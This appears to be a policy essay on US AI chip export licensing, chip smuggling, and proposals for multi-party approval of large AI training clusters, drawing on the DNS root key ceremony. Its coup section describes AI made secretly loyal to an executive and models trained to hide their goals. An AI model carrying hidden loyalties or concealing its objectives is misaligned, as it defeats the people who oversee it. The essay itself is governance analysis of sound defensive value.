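The official average wait rose from 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year to 62 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came before the Trump administration took office, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts the average for 2024 at 60 days. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), however, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the increase on the bureau's current leadership.

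Companies report much longer waits:

- Licences to send chips to allies such as Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.
- In early 2026, CSIS surveyed 31 companies, mostly large chip and technology exporters, and 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days.
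- A survey by the US-China Business Council (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Before this administration, 56% of companies said, comparable ones took one to three months.

Both surveys probably attracted companies with complaints. However, the official average could hide a serious backlog, because it covers only applications that BIS has processed. If BIS decided 80 applications in 40 days each and left 20 undecided for a year, its average would still be 40 days. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the last stage, waiting for instructions from BIS leaders.

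Some of the delay may be intentional. BIS says it has ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications, and granted only 16 new licences for companies on its trade blacklist in the last nine months of 2025. The previous administration had granted more than 2,100, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. The system exists to review such sales carefully, but long waits for sales to Japan are much harder to justify.

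Staff shortages have made the problem worse. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, add that departing senior officials took expertise that will be hard to replace. The shortage also has older causes. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), BIS had not done long-term workforce planning since 2016 despite a growing workload. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023.

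More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood, an option that favours large companies.

Nvidia's losses were much bigger. It took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, for H20 chips and parts it no longer expected to sell. It also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. These losses came from a decision to restrict the chip, so faster licence processing would not have avoided them. The cost to the economy was smaller, because Nvidia could use some of the manufacturing capacity for other customers.

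### Estimates of smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, since he had a strong incentive to deny it, but it doesn't help estimate the scale.

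Three kinds of evidence help show how many AI chips are smuggled into China, and each has a different weakness. Criminal cases are the most specific, but they miss smugglers who were never caught. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips. If the charges are true, this figure is a minimum for the total number smuggled.

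Sales records can reveal some chip smuggling. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, citing contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. This figure is a minimum because journalists can't get every document.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used news reports and other indirect evidence to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a major source of supply.

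BIS could narrow the range of smuggling estimates by counting chips at their supposed destinations. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries, but these covered every kind of product it controls. Checking a random sample of data centres that bought restricted chips would be more useful, because the share of missing chips would give an estimate that did not depend on tips.

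### How far the controls held China back

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that China had about 15% of the computing power in its dataset, and the United States about 75%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total and may understate China's share, because Chinese owners have good reasons to keep their machines secret.

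China would probably have had more advanced chips without the controls, but these figures cannot show how many more. American companies had more money and had started earlier, and separate controls on manufacturing equipment limited the chips China could make. Chinese companies could also rent chips in Southeast Asia, so the licences may have changed where they did their computing more than how much they did. If Chinese developers release fewer or weaker models after losing rented capacity under the November rule, that would suggest that renting had let them get around much of the older controls.

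A smaller supply of chips also does not stop particular harmful uses. Running a model for a cyberattack takes far less computing power than training it, and anyone can download China's open models.

### Who gets to build

Export licensing gives the US government power over data centres in other countries, and the exceptions mostly favour large American companies. If Microsoft wants to build a data centre in Malaysia, the exporters supplying it need only report certain details, but a Malaysian company ordering 5,000 chips needs a licence, even if it plans to serve only local hospitals.

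In the UAE, the licence-free list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The only local companies on it are G42 and Core42, whose approval expires in April 2027, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. They will have to apply again unless they become US companies by then.

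Supporters can argue that a few large operators are easier to monitor than hundreds of small ones. The US government can inspect Microsoft's records and punish its executives, but has much less power over a new company with unknown owners. A large operator also has more to lose from a smuggling scandal. If advanced AI could help an adversary design weapons, limiting the number of buyers may be worth some loss of competition.

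Opponents worry about how the government will use this power. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies' affiliates, then suspended the rule after trade talks with China. Timura and Toussaint describe export controls as a bargaining chip. Warren points out in her letter that officials and companies from the UAE had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures before the country got easier access to chips. That does not prove a deal. BIS also issued the July rule without public comment. Countries that cannot rely on US approval have a reason to buy Chinese chips once those are good enough, which would weaken the controls.

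The case for concentration depends on whether a company's nationality is a good guide to the risk of smuggling. The Super Micro charges give reason to doubt that it is, since the company is American and one of the accused sat on its board. The charges are weaker evidence about data centre operators, because Super Micro makes servers and chips are harder to steal from a site that is running them. Even so, an exemption based on regular inspections would address smuggling more directly than one based on where a company has its headquarters, and the Malaysian company could also qualify.

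## Proposals for shared control of large AI computing clusters

Export licences affect who gets AI chips, but the owner of a data centre usually decides what to run on them. Some proposals would require several parties to agree before anyone trained a very powerful model on a large cluster, meaning thousands of linked AI chips. No AI company appears to run a cluster this way today, but the people who manage the internet's naming system have worked under a similar rule since 2010.

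### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, the domain name system finds the server it belongs to. A security layer called DNSSEC lets computers check that the answer is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures up to a single root key. Anyone who controlled that key could make false records look genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in secure devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Its IANA staff, who manage the root, cannot normally use the key on their own.

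IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets out who must attend a key ceremony. Each device needs 3 of its 7 smart cards, and the cardholders come from outside the staff. Two other people open the safes, a witness checks each step against a script, and an outside auditor attends. At least 13 people must be present. IANA tries to get at least four cardholders to each ceremony in case one can't take part.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* usually lists four ceremonies a year. At each one, the participants use the root key to sign a set of working keys, which another organisation then uses for three months to sign the records. The signatures eventually expire, so if the cardholders stopped meeting, the checks would fail without anyone deciding to shut them down.

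The arrangement faced its most serious difficulties in 2020. On February 11, the day before a ceremony, a safe in California would not open because its lock had failed. Drilling through the lock took about 20 hours, according to Davies in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. The ceremony took place on February 16, four days late. The delay did no harm because the previous ceremony had produced enough signatures to last until the end of March.

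Then the pandemic stopped the cardholders from travelling. Without another ceremony, the checks would have started failing in July, according to the industry news site Domain Incite. Four cardholders therefore gave their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them on April 23 while the cardholders took part remotely. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three. Pavez (2020) announced that ICANN's board had approved a similar plan for February 2021, with seven local staff in the room.

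The system kept working, but in April 2020 one employer held enough credentials to reach the quorum. Outsiders could watch for misuse on a live video stream, but this was a weaker check than being able to withhold a card.

ICANN replaces the root key itself much more slowly. It generated the current key in April 2024 and switched to it on October 11, 2026. The switch happened on schedule, although some systems reportedly had problems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

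### Choosing a quorum

A quorum should be high enough to stop a few corrupt holders from misusing the system, but low enough for honest holders to assemble. Suppose there are seven holders. Each is available 90% of the time and has a 10% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them are available, or corruptible, is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{7}\binom{7}{i}\,q^{i}(1-q)^{7-i}$$

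with *q* equal to 0.9 for availability and 0.1 for corruption.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance that enough holders are corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | Almost 100% | 52% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.02% |
| 7 of 7 | 48% | 0.00001% |

The best quorum depends on whether a missed decision or an abuse would do more harm. With four ceremonies a year, a 5-of-7 rule would leave at least one ceremony without a quorum in about 10% of years, which is a lot for a system that much of the internet uses. For a cluster that could train a dangerous model, a missed week would mostly cost money, while a single abuse might be irreversible. A higher quorum therefore makes more sense for the cluster, but it also makes obstruction easier. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three holders can block a decision, whether they are worried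 about safety or want to hold back a competitor.

These figures are valid only if the holders are independent. If all seven work for one employer, and there is a 10% chance that it orders them to misuse the system and they obey, the risk of abuse is at least 10% under any quorum. That is more than 500 times the risk calculated for a 5-of-7 quorum of independent holders. Seven agencies that answer to the same president have the same problem.

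Partial dependence can be nearly as bad. If only three of the seven share an employer with a 10% chance of being corrupt, the risk under a 3-of-7 rule rises from 2.6% to about 10%, because the employer can reach the quorum alone. Under a 5-of-7 rule it rises to 0.5%, because the employer still needs two outsiders.

Holders can also become unavailable at the same time, as they did in 2020. IANA's solution allowed signing to continue but made the credentials less independent. With the invented numbers, moving four of the seven credentials to one employer would raise the risk of abuse to about 10%.

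### Why the cluster matters

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Officials can detect, measure and withhold it, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

Whoever controls a cluster decides how many copies of a model to run, and for whom. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a projection that the largest AI company will be able to perform about $10^{23}$ operations a second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. If AI could match human experts using as much computation as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

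Davidson and colleagues fear that a head of state, military leader or company executive could use these copies to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A leader could replace those people with AI that obeys one person. An executive could also have AI train its successors to be secretly loyal to the executive, and a military could later deploy them without knowing. A few people could also keep the strongest hacking and planning abilities to themselves, leaving nobody else with AI good enough to stop them.

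The threat depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and political strategy. The two routes that rely on loyal AI also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals, which makes secret loyalty plausible, but they are far from showing that such a model could pass military testing and help stage a coup.

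The report recommends that AI companies make rules against helping with coups, have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and adopt security measures that bind even senior executives. Companies should also share information about how they use computing power and give several independent groups access to their strongest models. Governments should require these measures and buy military AI from more than one provider.

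Some of the recommendations call for shared approval. AI research that uses more computing power could need sign-off from more people, and contracts could let a government and a company each veto particularly dangerous projects. Davidson and colleagues consider such contracts especially promising because they would be relatively easy to introduce.

Keyholders would need to know what they were approving. At a root key ceremony, participants can check a short, predictable procedure against a script. A training run may last months, and its purpose can be hard to see from outside. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors who could examine a model's training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model missed it. Keyholders would need similar access, or advisers who had it.

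### Licences for large training runs

The main designs put the approval in different places:

| Design | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute licence | Each large training run | A regulator, perhaps with other parties |
| Licensed chips | Continued use of the chips | Whoever signs the licences or the rules |
| Treaty | Large clusters and their locations | Member states, through a joint body |
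| Jointly owned project | The project's major decisions | Its partner states |

A compute licence would need the least new technology. A developer would describe its planned run to a regulator, and neither the developer nor a cloud company could lawfully start it without permission. The licence would cover models that a company never releases, which reviews timed to a product launch can miss.

Sastry and colleagues discuss building approval requirements into computing clusters, so that several parties could digitally vote on or veto how a cluster uses large amounts of computing power. They compare this with the locks on some nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person. For example, a company, its regulator and an independent auditor could each hold a key.

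The policy proposal has no working prototype or detailed cost estimate. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing can invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover.

Delay could be expensive even if the review were cheap. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so a four-day wait like the one the jammed safe caused would cost about $19 million if the chips stood idle. The developer could avoid most of this cost by requesting approval early, just as IANA signs its keys before it needs them.

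### Chips that need renewed permission

A licence on paper depends on the owner obeying it. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, consider chips that would enforce the licence themselves. In the simplest version:

1. A licensing authority issues a digitally signed licence that lets a particular chip do a set amount of work.
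2. A secure part of the chip checks the signature and keeps count.
3. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

Offline licensing is so named because the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. The chip could require signatures from several authorities so that they share control.

Aarne and colleagues found that phones and AI chips already contain many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers would have to strengthen these features before they could reliably resist a determined owner. In a 2024 paper, James Petrie estimated that a basic version could reach suitable existing chips through a software update within a year. That version would remain vulnerable to physical tampering, though tampering with thousands of chips might be expensive.

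*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a system called FlexHEG. A small supervisory processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on training. It could prove to outsiders that the owner was following the rules without revealing the model or its data.

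FlexHEG could also enforce an agreement between states. The states would negotiate a set of rules, and the chips would accept a change to the rules only if it carried the required signatures. Once the states had signed, the chips would apply the rules automatically, so no official would need to approve each run. This would be much faster than committee review, but a badly written rule would apply everywhere at once.

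Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare designs ranging from software changes to new hardware. They focus on one that places the supervisory processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip. They thought the technology could be ready by 2027. The analysis is useful, but it comes from the system's designers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing simpler measures in parallel. One is offline licensing. Another is to limit each chip's high-speed data exchange to a fixed set of other chips, so that a buyer could not easily combine small batches into a large cluster.

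Nvidia has objected strongly to remote controls. Its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist, but the security argument is a good one. A single flaw in a common licensing system could let an attacker disable clusters worldwide, or approve work that the legitimate signers had refused. Foreign buyers may also reject chips with remote controls. A week before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

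New controls would not cover most of the chips already in use unless owners updated or replaced those chips. An independent team with physical access to a prototype could test how hard the controls are to defeat. That evidence matters more than a list of security features, because a cluster's owner may have years of access to the chips and the resources of a government.

### A treaty with approved sites

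In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in declared sites that the coalition could monitor.

The two limits reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so a single unmonitored cluster could not easily break the training limit.

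MIRI's draft also bans some AI research, partly because better training methods could make small clusters dangerous. This ban would be much harder to enforce than controls on large data centres, because those need buildings and a great deal of electricity, while a small group can develop an algorithm almost anywhere.

MIRI's researchers believed that the plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it immediately, but accepted that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. No states have tried the full system. Nuclear inspections offer some experience with declared sites, but inspectors who find a computing cluster would still have to work out what its chips are computing.

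The treaty would work best if the United States and China could each verify compliance without relying on the other. Two rival states are less likely than two agencies of one government to be corrupt in the same way. But they are more likely to accuse each other of cheating, and if the main approvals required both states' consent, either could halt the system.

### A jointly owned project

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest modelling an international AI project on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. They argue that this model fits advanced AI better than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because most uses of AI will probably be commercial.

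Intelsat's partners shared ownership and voted according to their investment. At first the American member, Comsat, had 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so Comsat needed support from partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. The other members together had 39%, so they could not overrule Comsat. A 1973 agreement capped any member's vote at 40%.

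Under a similar rule for AI, the lead country would need its partners' agreement to start a major training run. Only members would share control, so China or a poorer country outside the project would have no vote. Small members might follow the lead country because they depended on it for security or chips.

Intelsat is good evidence that states can jointly own an important commercial technology, but weaker evidence that they could safely control advanced AI, because a satellite operator could not use its satellites to replace an army or automate its own research. Hadshar also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, which advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A joint project might be safer than one run by a single state but more dangerous than several competing companies under effective regulation.

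### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is a convenient way to decide which training runs need approval, because regulators can measure planned computing power before a model exists but can test its capabilities only once training has begun. However, the threshold may be a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be.

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A rule that starts at $10^{26}$, as the FRONTIER Act's definition does, would miss most of them.

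Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish drew the same lesson, saying that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes its training is unusually efficient.

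The table shows what different thresholds might mean in practice, assuming each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Training threshold | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ operations | 32,000 | $140 million |
| $10^{25}$ operations | 3,200 | $14 million |
| $10^{24}$ operations | 320 | $1.4 million |

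A lower threshold would cover more of the powerful models, but also more harmless ones, and it would extend the review requirement to universities and small companies, which can least afford it. It would also go out of date. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, lowering the threshold from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ would offset about two years of efficiency gains.

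Kaplan's disclosure also worries people who want a treaty. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them was monitored. If smaller, unmonitored clusters can exploit them too, publication could help secret projects. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers had hoped.

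Vladimir Nesov replied that the damage depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most Claude models, so its strongest ones may have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. If Fable 5 had needed $3 \times 10^{26}$ and newer methods were three times as efficient, a developer would still need $10^{26}$ to match it. These numbers are guesses, but the point is sound. Monitoring could still delay the most capable models even if it no longer caught everything near the frontier. MIRI's limit is also a hundred times lower than $10^{26}$, so the disclosure weakens it less than it weakens the American bills.

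A training threshold also misses anyone who runs millions of copies of an existing model without training a new one, which matters especially for the risk of a coup. Extra computing power can also make the same model more capable. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it had more computing power to work out its answers. A rule meant to stop one person from taking over a cluster should therefore apply to all large jobs. These would include routine commercial services, so approvers would need to give those services standing permission and concentrate on unusual uses.

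A sensible rule might first screen systems by computing power and then test their capabilities. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do, as well as the size of a training run.

### The power of the approvers

A body that can stop every large cluster would have enormous power. It could refuse permission to political opponents, or let one company train a new model while its competitors waited. Its members could also agree to keep the strongest AI for their own governments, creating the exclusive access that the system was designed to prevent.

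A review body is more dangerous if it also operates the cluster. Davidson and colleagues warn that few outsiders could check the work of a single national project, because nobody else would have comparable AI. The government and the military would then depend on one provider. A body that can only refuse permission is safer because it cannot direct millions of AI workers, but it can still favour a cluster's owner by refusing everyone else.

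Davidson and colleagues recommend that legislators, courts and ideally allied nations oversee any centralised project, and that formal rules govern how officials may use the AI. Several companies could also sell access to the project's models. A licensing body would need similar protections, including a way for developers to challenge a refusal. FlexHEG's designers want the system to be open source so that rival states can check that it enforces only the rules they agreed to.

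Supporters can reply that a few chief executives already control the largest clusters, and that the proposals would at least require them to persuade someone else. This argument is convincing only if the new approvers are independent. A regulator that always does what the president wants would give the president a veto but add little protection for the public.

The approvers would also have to decide what happens when permission expires. If a cluster stops whenever they fail to meet, a dispute between two governments could cut off hospitals that use its models. If permission renews automatically, an approver can no longer stop an abuse simply by withholding renewal. The approvers could let existing services continue for several months, as IANA did during the pandemic, while making new training runs wait. But longer permissions would give an owner more time to misuse the cluster after the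 approvers have changed their minds.

An AI company could test part of a shared control system without special chips or a treaty. It could require approval from five of seven keyholders from different employers before running its largest internal jobs, then record how often the keyholders refused, how long they took and how often too few were available. This would show how much shared approval delays or blocks work. However, the company could probably override a software lock on its own machines, so the trial would not show whether shared approval could restrain an owner determined to get around it.
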